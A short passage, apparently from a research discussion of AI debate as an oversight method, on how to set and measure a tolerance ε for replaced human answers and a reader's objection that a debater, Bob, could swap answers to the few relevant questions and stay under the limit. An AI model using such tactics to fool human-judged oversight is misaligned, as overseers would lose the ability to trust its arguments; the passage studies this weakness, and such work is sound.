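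It is also unclear how to measure ε when people are the only source of answers. For some questions, a team of experts with more time could provide better answers for comparison. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. This would make the system as cautious as it can be while still doing useful work, but wouldn't show that it is cautious enough.

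One reader doubted that many important arguments could survive this test. Suppose people could somehow tell whether any program will ever stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can replace the answers to all of them and stay well below the limit. Alice could then win only by proving the result without help from people.
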